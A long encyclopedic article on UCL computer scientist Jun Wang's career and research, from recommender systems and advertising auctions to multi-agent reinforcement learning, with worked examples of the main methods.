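# Jun Wang (University College London): career and research

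## Education, university posts and industry roles

Jun Wang (汪军) is a professor of computer science at University College London (UCL), where he has worked since 2007. He began in information retrieval, the study of how to find and rank documents and other items that meet a person's need, and wrote his doctoral thesis on recommender systems, which suggest books or songs a customer may like. He then studied the automated auctions that sell online advertising. Later he moved to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward over time. He worked especially on the case where many such systems learn alongside one another. His latest papers are about agents that use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to plan and act.

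### Namesakes

The open computer science bibliography dblp distinguishes some 150 researchers named Jun Wang by number and lists the UCL professor as *Jun Wang 0012*. In the spring of 2025, his entry held 66 journal articles, 206 conference papers and 223 preprints. The totals include some works twice because dblp counts a preprint and its published version separately.

The namesake most easily mistaken for him also worked in London in the same field. This other Jun Wang (number 0032) studied at Queen Mary University of London and wrote papers with Thomas Roelleke on the probability theory behind search engines. Webis' *Jun Wang* lists two of these papers at SIGIR, the main conference in information retrieval, in 2006 and 2008. UCL's Wang also had a paper on probabilistic models at the 2006 meeting. The two men can be told apart by their doctorates, since CSAuthors' *Jun Wang* dates the Queen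 Mary thesis to 2011, three years after the UCL professor's.

Job titles and affiliations may not distinguish the UCL professor from other researchers named Jun Wang. Dr Jun Wang of Queen Mary University of London, a cancer researcher, became a Turing Fellow in 2021, and the UCL professor has held the same title. Other Jun Wangs in dblp are affiliated with organisations that also figure in the UCL professor's career. Two work for the Chinese technology company Huawei, one in Hangzhou and one in California, and others belong to Microsoft, Southeast University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

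Co-authors are usually a better guide than affiliations to which Jun Wang wrote a paper. *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, May 2026), which sets out a route to artificial general intelligence, lists a Jun Wang alongside Muning Wen and Weinan Zhang. The Jun Wang numbered 0012 had already written with both, for instance in a 2024 paper on training language-model agents.

### Education

Wang comes from Jiangsu province in eastern China. His doctoral thesis, *Relevance Models for Collaborative Filtering* (Wang, 2008), ends with a short CV that gives the dates of his education. He left Jinling High School in Nanjing in 1993. In 1997 he received a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Southeast University, also in Nanjing, and then spent three years in industry. He joined the National University of Singapore in 2000 as a research assistant in computer science. He completed his MSc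 in 2003 with a thesis on finding and tracking human faces in compressed video, so that computers could index footage by its content.

In July 2003 Wang moved to Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Marcel Reinders, whose expertise was in machine learning, supervised his doctorate. Arjen de Vries, of the research institute CWI in Amsterdam, co-supervised it and contributed expertise in information retrieval. Wang, who had worked on video until then, credits both with drawing him into the field.

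Wang spent three months of 2006 at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, under Stephen Robertson and Michael Taylor. He got the first idea for one of his thesis chapters from conversations there. Robertson, who had helped create BM25, a standard formula for scoring how well a document matches a query, later sat on his thesis committee. That same year Wang won the best paper prize at SIGIR's doctoral consortium, a session for research students, with the abstract *Probabilistic relevance models for collaborative filtering* (2006). He defended his thesis on 7 April 2008, nine months after starting work in London.

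Its subject is collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the recorded preferences of many. Such a system can recommend a film without any data on its plot or cast, because people with similar tastes enjoyed it. Researchers had developed these methods largely apart from the theory of search engines, and Wang set out to join the two by applying a concept from search, relevance, to recommendation. Relevance is the match between a person's need and an item. Search engine users type their need as a query, but a recommender has to infer it from the person's history.

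Wang argued that services such as Amazon and the music site Last.fm often need a recommender to put the few best items at the top of a list. They must frequently do this for people who never rate anything, using a log of what those people played or bought. Most researchers at the time treated recommendation as predicting a rating, such as how many stars a user would give a film, and the public Netflix competition rewarded that approach. Wang also showed that the two popular techniques of the day, comparing users with each other and comparing items with each other, each capture only part of the available evidence.

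The last part of the thesis covers recommendation without a central server. Wang and his Delft colleagues developed methods that let computers in a peer-to-peer network exchange taste profiles directly and compute recommendations among themselves. They applied these methods to Tribler, a file-sharing system, and to the "Wi-Fi Walkman", a handheld music player that swapped songs and suggestions with others over a wireless network.

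### University College London

Wang joined UCL as a lecturer in July 2007. He was first based at UCL's campus at Adastral Park, the research site of the telecommunications company BT outside Ipswich, according to the address given in Wang, Robertson and colleagues (2008).

Wang was a full professor by the time he gave a talk at Nanjing University, apparently in April 2017. The talk notice, *Artificial Collective Intelligence*, also introduces him as director of UCL's programme in web science and big data. *Jun Wang*, a profile from the John Hopcroft Center for Computer Science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes him as Chair Professor and founding director of the MSc in Web Science and Big Data Analytics. The profile is undated, but it lists a role at the 2018 SIGIR conference as recent service, so it probably dates from around 2018.

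A copy of Wang's UCL home page, *Jun Wang*, also lists an affiliation with the UCL Centre for Artificial Intelligence and a fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Turing Fellows keep their university jobs, so he held the fellowship alongside his professorship. The newest paper on the page appeared at a 2019 conference, so the page is good evidence that he was a Turing Fellow around that time, but no evidence that he is one now.

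His UCL professorship is well documented for the years since. *On Realization of Intelligent Decision Making in the Real World* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, January 2024) lists him at UCL's computer science department, and dblp lists him there and at the Centre for Artificial Intelligence in an entry that runs into 2025. His directorship of the master's programme is harder to date. ShanghaiTech University's *Distinguished Adjunct Professors* (2024) still calls him its director, but the wording follows the Chinese biography from the Nanjing talk almost phrase by phrase, and even repeats its count of "more than 100" papers, which he had long since passed. The university probably reused an old text, and he may have stopped directing the programme years earlier.

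### Ties to industry and to China

Biographies of Wang tend to run company names together, though the relationships behind them differ a good deal.

| Organisation | Kind of tie | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research, Cambridge | Post: three-month internship, 2006 | Wang's thesis |
| MediaGamma, a UCL start-up | Post: co-founder and chief scientist | John Hopcroft Center for Computer Science, about 2018 |
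| Youlu (优路), a Beijing start-up | Post: founder | Wang's Nanjing talk, about 2017 |
| ShanghaiTech University | Post: distinguished adjunct professor | ShanghaiTech University, January 2024 |
| Digital Brain Laboratory, Shanghai | Post of unknown rank: second address on a paper | Wen and colleagues, January 2024 |
| Last.fm, Passiv Systems, Massive Analytic, Context Scout, Polecat | Advisory role: technical adviser | John Hopcroft Center for Computer Science, about 2018 |
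| BT, Microsoft, Yahoo, Alibaba, Didi | Projects | John Hopcroft Center for Computer Science, about 2018 |
| Huawei | Co-authorship | dblp, to 2025 |

The only source for the advisory roles and company projects is a single profile, of a kind academics usually supply themselves, and it gives no dates or sums of money. Microsoft Research gave Wang an award in 2007 under a scheme called "Beyond Search", for work on the meaning of web content and the economics of the internet. Yahoo gave him one in 2014 from its programme for university staff. Of the two start-ups, MediaGamma grew out of his research on advertising auctions, and Youlu sold AI and data-mining services to online media, finance and e-commerce firms.

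ShanghaiTech appointed Wang as an adjunct professor in its School of Creativity and Art, alongside his main job in London. The school was an unexpected choice for a specialist in auctions and recommendation, but his listed interests partly explain it. They include "the fusion of artificial intelligence and art" as well as machine learning and multi-agent systems. He could take on computer science students there.

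Wang's link with Digital Brain Laboratory (上海数字大脑研究院) is closer than ordinary collaboration, though it is unclear how close. On the January 2024 paper, most authors list only universities, while Wang lists both the laboratory and UCL. Researchers do not normally list an institution unless they have worked for it in some capacity, but the paper does not state his title or how long he held it. The work was plainly a project of the laboratory, since its model is named DigitalBrain, or DB1. Wen and colleagues trained a single neural network of 1.3 billion parameters to treat very different decisions as one kind of problem, continuing a sequence, much as a language model continues a sentence. They report human-level performance on 870 tasks, including captioning images, playing video games, controlling robots and planning the shortest tour of a set of cities.

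Wang's documented tie to Huawei is co-authorship. In 2025 he published with Haitham Bou-Ammar on keeping a language model's answers safe while it generates them, and with Kun Shao and Jianye Hao on a small model that operates smartphone apps. All three co-authors have worked at Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research laboratory. Joint papers between universities and companies are routine and do not make the professor an employee. Two Huawei researchers share Wang's name, so their jobs can easily be mistaken for his.

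Wang's longest-running collaboration in China is with Weinan Zhang and Yong Yu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They have co-authored papers with him from his advertising research through to his work on language models, often with their students, and they contributed as much as he did to many of the methods he is known for.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

In his Nanjing talk, Wang began with single agents that had learned, from reward alone, to beat people at Atari games and Go. He said the next challenge was for large numbers of agents to learn to cooperate and compete.

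Suppose a woman can cycle to the office each morning, which takes 40 minutes, or walk 10 minutes to the station. On four days out of five the train is running and takes another 15 minutes. On the fifth it is delayed, and she can either wait, which takes 45 minutes in all, or take a bus, which takes 35. Her situation (at home, at the station with a train, or at the station without one) is the *state*, each choice is an *action*, and the *reward* is the time spent, counted as a negative number. A *Markov decision process* consists of these states, actions and rewards, together with the chances of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that those chances depend only on the present state and action. If today's delays depended on yesterday's, she would have to include yesterday's delay in the state.

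A *policy* is her rule for choosing: walk to the station, say, and take the bus if there is no train. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total future reward she can expect after taking it. If she chooses as well as possible from then on, it obeys the equation

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, the sum is over all s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available to her in s′. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less; for a short commute it can be 1. Walking to the station is worth −10 + 0.8 × (−15) + 0.2 × (−35) = −29, and cycling is worth −40, so she should walk to the station. Cycling would be better only if the train failed on more than three days in four.

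A newcomer does not know these chances, so she learns from experience. She keeps an estimate of each Q-value and after every trip moves it a small step towards what happened. If her estimate for the station is −29 and a delay makes today's journey 45 minutes, a step of one tenth takes it to −30.6. She also has to try the less promising option now and then, or she will never find out that it has improved. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to good mornings more likely, instead of choosing actions from a table of values like hers.

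## From search and recommendation to advertising auctions

### Predicting taste from other people's ratings

Wang's doctoral work on collaborative filtering addressed the problem that most people rate very few of the available items. Suppose a service is estimating how Anna would rate a film she has not seen. It can average the ratings that people with similar tastes gave the film, or Anna's own ratings of similar films. Both estimates are poor if few of those people rated the film and Anna has rated few films like it. Wang and his supervisors added a third source, the ratings that similar people gave to similar films, and combined all three. If the sources give estimates of 4, 3 and 5 stars and have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the combined estimate is 3.8 stars. Ratings from the third source are weaker evidence of Anna's own taste, but there are far more of them, so they help most when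 data are sparse.

### Portfolio theory of information retrieval

At UCL, Wang turned to how search engines order their results. The standard rule, the probability ranking principle, scores each document separately and lists them from most to least likely to be relevant. In *Mean-Variance Analysis* (2009), Wang argued that a search engine should instead optimise the top of the list as a whole.

He developed the idea with his UCL colleague Jianhan Zhu. Wang and Zhu (2009), in *Portfolio Theory of Information Retrieval*, borrowed from the theory of investment, in which a careful investor avoids holding only shares that rise and fall together. A search engine's estimates of relevance are uncertain too, and its errors often go together: if it has misread the query, every document that fits the misreading is useless. Their method picks the ranking that maximises

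E[R] − b · Var[R]

R is the relevance of the whole list, with higher places counting for more. Its expected value is Σ wᵢμᵢ, where μᵢ is the expected relevance of the document in place i and wᵢ is the weight of that place. Its variance is Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, where σᵢ is the uncertainty about document i and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between documents i and j. The number b sets how much the system avoids risk. At b = 0 the formula reduces to the old principle, and a negative b favours taking the risk of ranking for a single reading of the query.

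For example, a search for "jaguar" might find two pages about the car, with expected relevance 0.60 and 0.58, and one about the animal, with 0.50. Suppose each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.4, the car pages have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and −0.5 with the animal page, and the second place counts half as much as the first. Listing both car pages gives an expected relevance of 0.89 and a variance of 0.344. Listing the better car page and then the animal page gives an expected relevance of 0.85 and a variance of 0.12. If a list's score is its expected relevance minus b times its variance, then with b = 1 the mixed list scores 0.73 and the car list 0.546. The car list scores higher only if b is below about 0.18.

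Wang and Zhu reported better retrieval in tests on text collections, and other researchers applied the method to recommendation and advertising, according to *Multivariate Representation Learning for Information Retrieval* (2023). The method's main weakness is that it requires estimates of all those correlations. Portfolio methods often perform badly when the estimates are inaccurate, according to *Robust portfolio optimization for recommender systems considering uncertainty of estimated statistics* (2024). *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (2025) criticizes the theory for attaching uncertainty to each document's score when the ambiguity often lies in what the user meant. In the jaguar example, the two meanings enter only through the correlations, so the method doesn't guarantee a good result for the minority who want the animal.

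### How an advertising auction works

Wang came to regard advertising as another retrieval problem, in which a system matches adverts to people instead of documents to queries, but with prices and competitors. He set this out with Weinan Zhang and Shuai Yuan, who had both worked with him at UCL. Wang, Zhang and Yuan (2016), in *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting*, surveyed the field from click prediction to fraud, and the survey came out as a monograph in 2017. It traces real-time bidding, the sale of single advertising slots while a page loads, to exchanges that opened around 2005. A sale goes as follows:

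1. A person opens a web page, and the page sends a request for an advert to an *ad exchange*, the marketplace for slots.
2. The exchange invites bids from *demand-side platforms*, companies that bid on behalf of advertisers.
3. A platform may buy data on the person's past browsing. It estimates how likely the person is to click and returns a bid.
4. The exchange gives the slot to the highest bidder, who usually pays the second-highest bid, and notifies the winner.
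5. The winner's advert appears, typically within a tenth of a second of the request.
6. Tracking software records whether the person clicks and whether a purchase or other "conversion" follows.

The exchange and the platform each identify the person with a separate cookie, a small file in the browser. To match the two, one company places an invisible one-pixel image on a page and redirects the browser to the other company's server to fetch it, including the first company's identifier for the person in the address.

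Advertisers bid a price per thousand showings. If four advertisers bid $10, $8, $12 and $6, the third wins and pays the second-highest bid, $10 per thousand, or one cent for this showing. Under this rule, an advertiser does best to bid exactly what the slot is worth to it. If the slot is worth $12, bidding $14 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between $12 and $14, and the advertiser then pays more than the slot is worth. Bidding $9 loses a slot that it could have won for $10.

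### Bidding on a budget

That argument covers a single auction. An advertiser with a fixed budget for millions of auctions has less left for later slots each time it wins one, and bidding the full value may use up the budget by mid-morning. In *Optimal real-time bidding for display advertising*, Zhang, Yuan and Wang (2014) treated the bid as a function of the click probability θ and looked for the function that brings the most clicks within the budget.

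Let w(b) be the chance that a bid b wins. An auction then yields θ·w(b) expected clicks and costs at most b·w(b). The advertiser wants the largest total of clicks with total cost within the budget. The standard technique puts a price λ on the budget, equal to the number of extra clicks that one more unit of money would buy. At the best bid, the last unit spent on every kind of slot brings the same number of clicks:

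θ · w′(b) = λ · (w(b) + b · w′(b))

A simple curve for the chance of winning is w(b) = b/(b + c), where c is the bid that wins half the time, so a larger c means stiffer competition. Substituting it gives b² + 2cb = cθ/λ, and therefore

b = √(cθ/λ + c²) − c

With c = 50 and λ = 0.000005, the best bid is about 62 for a slot with a click probability of 0.001 and 100 for one with 0.002. Doubling the click probability raises the bid by only 62% because the chance of winning rises more slowly as bids increase. A bid of 62 already wins 55% of the time, and a bid of 100 wins 67%. In *Optimal Real-Time Bidding for Display Advertising*, a talk at Microsoft, Yuan and Zhang concluded that an advertiser should bid on many modest slots rather than concentrate on a few outstanding ones, because the modest ones were cheaper for what they delivered. They said that tests on recorded auctions and a live bidding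 system supported the method.

The formula rests on the strong assumptions that the chance of winning depends only on the bid and that the level of competition stays fixed throughout the campaign. Under the first assumption, a slot on a popular news site is no harder to win than one on an obscure blog with the same click probability. The winner also pays its own bid in the calculation, although most exchanges at the time charged the second-highest bid.

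Zhang, Wang and others addressed this last point themselves in *Bidding Machine* (2018). They noted that the 2014 approach suits first-price auctions, where winners pay what they bid, and proved that in second-price auctions the best bid is proportional to the click probability. With the same λ, the two bids above would be 200 and 400, though an advertiser would have to raise λ to keep within the same budget. Current practice still uses λ but is closer to the proportional rule than to the square-root formula. *DRIVE* (2026) describes modern automated bidding as multiplying each slot's value by a factor that depends on λ, and adjusting that factor as the market changes.

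### The iPinYou contest

In 2013, the Chinese advertising company iPinYou ran a bidding contest in three seasons. Each entrant's program received a budget and a stream of bid requests, and scored one point per click plus N points per conversion. N varied by advertiser. It was 10 for a tyre company and 1 for a seller of milk powder.

Yuan and Zhang said in their talk that their team won first prize in the third season. According to the Shanghai profile of Wang, his team won "the first global real-time bidding algorithm contest", which had over 80 participants. The talk is more reliable because Yuan and Zhang competed and specified the season.

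iPinYou released its records for research in March 2014. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2014), in *Real-Time Bidding Benchmarking with iPinYou Dataset*, used them to compare simple strategies. The training records alone covered 64.7 million bids, which had won 15.4 million showings and 11,557 clicks. For the test, a program went through later auctions in order and won whenever its bid exceeded the recorded price. The table gives total clicks for nine advertisers when the program had only a fraction of the money that iPinYou had originally spent.

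| Strategy | 1/32 of the money | 1/8 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same bid every time | 242 | 628 | 1,909 |
| A random bid | 238 | 638 | 1,906 |
| Click probability × the advertiser's past cost per click | 533 | 1,636 | 2,523 |
| Click probability × a factor tuned to the budget | 1,594 | 2,018 | 2,737 |

The last two strategies both bid in proportion to the click probability and differ only in the multiplier. The untuned one bid too high for a small budget and ran out of money early. With the smallest budget, tuning tripled the number of clicks.

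Most of that success came from the five advertisers in the second season, for whom the tuned strategy won 1,431 clicks, compared with 110 for constant bids. For the four advertisers in the third season, it won 163 clicks, compared with 132 for constant bids. A good bidding rule adds little when click predictions are weak, and the click predictor was far more accurate in the second season. iPinYou's technicians attributed the difference in accuracy to a different system for sorting users into groups.

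As acknowledged in the benchmark, replaying records also cannot show whether a person would have clicked in an auction that iPinYou lost, so a program gets no credit for bidding higher and winning it. The benchmark did not include the square-root formula, so these figures are not evidence for it.

### MediaGamma

Wang co-founded the start-up MediaGamma in 2014. Its first product was an exchange for advertising futures and options, where publishers and advertisers could agree in advance on the price and volume of ad slots. Such contracts protect both sides from swings in the auction price. Wang was chief technology officer and Rael Cline, a Cambridge finance graduate, was chief executive, according to UCLB's *MediaGamma secures seed funding for automated digital ad futures & options exchange* (2015). UCLB, the university's commercialisation company, invested alongside private backers, and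 a government programme had given £200,000 in grants. The exchange was still in a pilot at the time.

The company soon changed course. In October 2016 it launched a product that predicted web users' interests and demographic profile. UCLB's *MediaGamma launches next generation artificial intelligence product* (2016) advertised "over 90% certainty" for the product but did not describe a test. In 2018 the company developed Nozzle, a tool for brands that sell on Amazon.

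The two businesses separated in April 2020. Beeswax (2020), a New York company that provides bidding software, announced that it had acquired MediaGamma. Yuan, by then MediaGamma's head of data science, became Beeswax's director of data science, while Cline stayed with Nozzle, which remained independent. Both sides called the deal an asset sale, and the investor Parkwalk Advisors lists its holding as "Nozzle (previously Mediagamma)". The original company therefore seems to have sold its advertising technology and continued as Nozzle. Comcast's advertising business FreeWheel agreed to buy Beeswax in December 2020. The British marketing agency Optimizon later bought Nozzle, and Mergr's *Optimizon Acquires Nozzle* dates the purchase to September 2023.

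### From bidding to generating text

Bidding on a budget suits reinforcement learning because each bid affects the money left for later auctions, so a bidder needs a policy for the whole campaign. Zhang and colleagues had noted this in their benchmark, citing work on search advertising that used a Markov decision process. The state is the remaining budget and the number of auctions left, the action is the bid, and the reward is a click.

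Wang and his Shanghai collaborators soon applied the same tools to writing text, which does not look like a decision problem. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) adapted the *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, which had worked well for images. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real.

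With images, the discriminator's output shows how to change each pixel slightly so that the picture looks more real. Words are discrete, so they can't be adjusted slightly in the same way. The discriminator also scores only finished texts, so it gives no direct guidance on, for example, the fifth word of twenty. SeqGAN avoids both problems by treating the generator as a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the reward is the discriminator's score for the finished text.

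Training begins with the ordinary method, in which the generator learns to predict each next word of real texts. The discriminator then learns to separate real texts from the generator's. After that, the following cycle repeats:

1. The generator writes a text.
2. For each word in it, the program keeps the text up to that word and lets the generator complete the rest several times. The discriminator's average score for these completions estimates the word's Q-value.
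3. A policy gradient step makes words with high values more likely.
4. The generator writes a fresh batch of texts, and the discriminator trains on these and an equal number of real ones.

Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on artificial sequences from a known random source, which let them measure exactly how plausible the output was. On their error measure, where lower is better, SeqGAN scored 8.74, against 9.04 for next-word prediction alone and 10.31 for random output. Policy gradients that used a fixed measure of similarity to real text as the reward scored 8.95, so the trained discriminator accounted for part of SeqGAN's improvement.

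They also trained it on 16,394 Chinese quatrains and asked 70 experts whether each of 60 poems was written by a person. The experts said yes for 60% of the real poems, 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of those from a model trained on next-word prediction. The result is impressive, but the test had only 20 poems of each kind, each 20 characters long. Training could also become unstable, because the discriminator's scores became misleading if the generator took many steps between discriminator updates.

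*IRGAN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) brought the approach back to search. Instead of writing text, the generator picks documents from a fixed collection that might pass for relevant, and the discriminator learns to tell them from documents that people have marked as relevant. Choosing a document is a discrete choice, like choosing a word, so the generator again learns by policy gradient. Either network can then serve as the search engine. In web search, the better version put 24% more relevant documents in the top five than the strongest rival method, but the gain in question answering was only 2.4%. In theory, the generator ends up matching the true pattern of relevance and the discriminator can only guess, but Wang and colleagues found that sometimes only one of the two networks improved much.

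MediaGamma hoped to use GANs to produce personalised advertising images and text, according to its undated profile on the recruitment site Wellfound. Text generation, however, moved away from GANs. Today's chatbots rely on large transformer networks that first learn by next-word prediction, the method SeqGAN was meant to improve on, from vastly more text than Yu and colleagues used. Developers then train them with policy gradients, rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check, whereas SeqGAN rewarded text that passed as human writing.

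## Learning among many agents

An advertiser's bidding program competes with other programs that are also learning, so a bid that won last week may lose today. Around 2017 Wang began working on the general problem, *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which several agents learn at once and each one's reward depends on what the others do.

Learning among many agents raises two difficulties that a single learner does not face. First, the other agents are part of each agent's environment, which changes whenever they update their policies, so Q-values learned earlier go out of date. Second, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If an agent and its 10 neighbours each have 5 possible actions, there are 5¹¹ = 48,828,125 joint actions in every state, and each additional neighbour multiplies that number by five.

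### StarCraft battles and the MAgent simulator

Wang's first prominent multi-agent system, BiCNet, learned to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft. Peng, Wen and colleagues built it at UCL and the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, and described it in *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* (2017). Ying Wen was joint first author, and Yaodong Yang, who became Wang's main collaborator in this field, was a co-author.

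BiCNet arranges the soldiers of a team in a fixed order and gives each a copy of the same policy network. Each copy passes one short list of numbers to the next soldier in line and another to the previous one, so every soldier's action can depend on what the whole team observes. A soldier's reward is the health lost by the enemies it is dealing with, minus the health lost by the team-mates around it. The enemy was the game's built-in program, which never changed its policy. The team as a whole therefore faced an ordinary Markov decision process, which removed much of the first difficulty.

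With 15 marines against 16, BiCNet won 71% of its battles, and CommNet, an earlier network for communicating agents, won 68%. With 10 marines against 13 zerglings, BiCNet won 64% and its best rival 57%. With five marines on each side, CommNet won 95% and BiCNet 92%. Each figure comes from 100 games, so gaps of this size could be chance. BiCNet's units learned to retreat under fire and return, to draw enemies away from teammates, and to concentrate fire without wasting shots on a dying target. Peng and colleagues called this coordination "human-level" because experienced players use the same tactics, but the system had not yet played against people.

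StarCraft battles involve a few dozen units at most. Wang studied larger populations with Weinan Zhang and Yong Yu, his partners on SeqGAN. *MAgent* (Zheng, Jiacheng Yang and colleagues, 2017) presented a simulator that can run up to a million agents on a single server with a graphics processor. The agents move, turn and attack on a large grid. They share one network, which also receives each agent's identity number so that they can behave differently.

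The simulator came with three games. In one, predators learned to surround their prey. In another, agents gathered food and attacked any rival that came close. In the third, two armies of hundreds fought each other. The work was a demonstration without measured results, but other researchers adopted the simulator. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making* (2025) still lists it among the field's research platforms.

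### Mean field learning

Learning in a large population of agents is harder than simulating one because there are so many joint actions. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo et al., 2018) handles this with an approximation from physics that replaces the pull of many particles on one with their average pull. Wang wrote the paper with Yaodong Yang, Rui Luo and Minne Li at UCL and Ming Zhou and Weinan Zhang in Shanghai. They presented it at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

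It starts by splitting agent j's Q-value into pairs, one for each of its N neighbours:

Qʲ(s, a) = (1/N) · Σₖ Qʲ(s, aʲ, aᵏ)

Here a is the joint action, aʲ is the agent's own action and aᵏ is the action of neighbour k. The split treats the neighbours' effects as separate and adds them up, so strictly it leaves out a trap that works only when two neighbours close in together.

The next step replaces the neighbours with their average. Each action becomes a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. If six of ten neighbours attack, three advance and one waits, the mean action āʲ is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0). Each neighbour's action equals this mean plus a deviation. Yang and colleagues expanded the pair terms around the mean. The deviations sum to zero, so the first-order terms cancel and only a second-order error remains:

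Qʲ(s, a) ≈ Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ)

The error is at most M, an upper bound on how quickly the slope of the Q-value can change. The error is small if the Q-value is nearly linear in the neighbours' actions, or if the neighbours are alike enough for their errors to cancel.

The agent now needs only the number of neighbours that chose each action, not which ones did. Ten neighbours can divide among five actions in 1,001 ways, so there are 5 × 1,001 = 5,005 combinations of the agent's own action and the neighbour counts, nearly 10,000 times fewer than the 48.8 million joint actions. In practice, a neural network takes the state and the mean action as inputs, and its size does not grow with the number of agents.

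Learning then follows the usual pattern:

Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ) ← (1 − α) · Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ) + α · [rʲ + γ · vʲ(s′)]

The step size is α, and vʲ(s′) is the value the agent expects from the next state if everyone follows their current policies. Yang and colleagues illustrated the rule with nine agents on a grid who each choose up or down and earn 2 points if all four neighbours make the same choice. The game has no future states to consider. If an agent's estimate for that case is 0.82 and it receives 2, then with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to about 0.94, and after enough rounds it reaches 2.

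Each agent needs the average action to choose its own, but that average depends on what every agent chooses. The agents therefore choose using the previous average, then compute a new one. They pick each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where the "temperature" T controls randomness. They choose almost at random when T is high and nearly always take the action with the highest Q when T is near zero.

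Yang and colleagues gave a proof that the Q-values converge to those of a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. It has four conditions:

- The game has finitely many states, rewards are bounded, and the agents try every action in every state without end.
- The step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.
- The temperature falls to zero, so that the agents end up taking the best action.
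- At every point in training, the game defined by the current Q-values has an equilibrium of a special kind. Either it is the best possible outcome for everyone, or it is a saddle point, where an agent cannot gain by deviating and cannot lose if the others deviate.

Few real games meet the last condition. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that it was strong and reported that learning converged without it. The proof also has a gap, because one step shows that the policies settle only if T is greater than K/2, where K measures how sharply Q-values respond to actions, but the third condition requires T to go to zero. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

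In the first experiment, 100, 500 or 1,000 agents each picked a whole number from 0 to 9, and the group scored highest when the numbers added up to about 445. Every method did well with 100 agents, which was easy because random picks add up to about 450. With 1,000 agents, random picks add up to about 4,500, where the score is almost zero. The mean field methods learned to hit the target with both 500 and 1,000 agents, while the other four methods failed.

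The second experiment used the Ising model, in which atoms in a magnet tend to point the same way as their neighbours until heat disrupts them. Yang and colleagues treated each atom on a 20 × 20 grid as an agent rewarded for pointing the same way as its neighbours. The agents were not given the physical formula, yet their alignment at each temperature closely matched that in a standard simulation, and order broke down at the same temperature, about 1.2 in the model's units. This is the most convincing of the three tests because the right answer was known in advance.

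The third was a MAgent battle with 64 soldiers a side. After 2,000 rounds of practice, the mean field version of Q-learning clearly beat ordinary Q-learning, in which each soldier ignores the others' actions. The ranking was the same with armies of 8, 144 and 256. But ordinary Q-learning beat the mean field version of a policy gradient method by a wide margin, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered at least as much as the averaging.

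### When one neighbour matters more

If nine of an agent's ten neighbours are idle and the tenth attacks, the mean action is 10% attack, whether the attacker is a sniper with a clear shot or a scout at the edge of view. The network can distinguish the two cases only if the state includes the difference. Averaging works best when the agents are numerous and similar, like the atoms in a magnet, and it works poorly when one neighbour decides the outcome.

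One remedy is to keep several averages. In *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2020) sorted agents into types and gave each type its own mean action. The types were either known beforehand or learned from observation. In tests on MAgent games, the method beat algorithms that treat all agents as one type. The increase in the number of cases is modest, from 5,005 to 79,380 for ten neighbours split evenly between two types.

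More recent methods use the plain average of 2018 mainly as a starting point, and some weight the neighbours individually. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives more weight to neighbours with a larger causal effect on the agent. *Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game* (2025) learns the weights by training a network to predict rewards, on the reasoning that the agents worth attending to are those that help predict the reward. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) addresses another limitation, the assumption that all agents act at the same time.

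### Updating one agent at a time

The mean field method reduces what each agent has to consider, but the agents still change their policies simultaneously, which can make the result worse even when they share a goal. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each pick a number and both receive the product. Suppose their policies pick −0.25 and 0.25 on average, and each may shift its average by up to 1. The first agent, assuming that the other stays positive, moves up to 0.75. The second, assuming that the first stays negative, moves down to −0.75. Each expects to raise the product, but it falls from −0.06 to −0.56. If the second agent waits for the first to move, it moves up to 1.25 instead, and the product is 0.94.

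By then Wang's collaborator Yaodong Yang, the corresponding author, had moved to Peking University, and another collaborator, Ying Wen, was at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The joint first authors were Jakub Grudzien Kuba, of Oxford and Huawei's British research arm, and Ruiqing Chen of ShanghaiTech.

They built on *trust region* methods for single agents, which limit how far a policy may change in one update. The estimated benefit of a new policy comes from data gathered under the old one, so it is reliable only nearby. Kuba and colleagues extended this to teams with a formula for the *advantage* of a joint action, meaning how much better it is than the team's average under its current policies:

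A(s, a¹, …, aⁿ) = A¹(s, a¹) + A²(s, a¹, a²) + … + Aⁿ(s, a¹, …, aⁿ)

Each term is the gain from one agent's choice, given the choices of the agents before it. If every agent in turn makes its own term positive, the total must be positive. An update goes as follows:

1. The team acts under its current policies and estimates the advantage of each joint action it took.
2. The algorithm draws a random order of the agents.
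3. The first agent improves its policy within its trust region.
4. Each later agent does the same, after reweighting the data by how much more or less likely the earlier agents have become to take the recorded actions.

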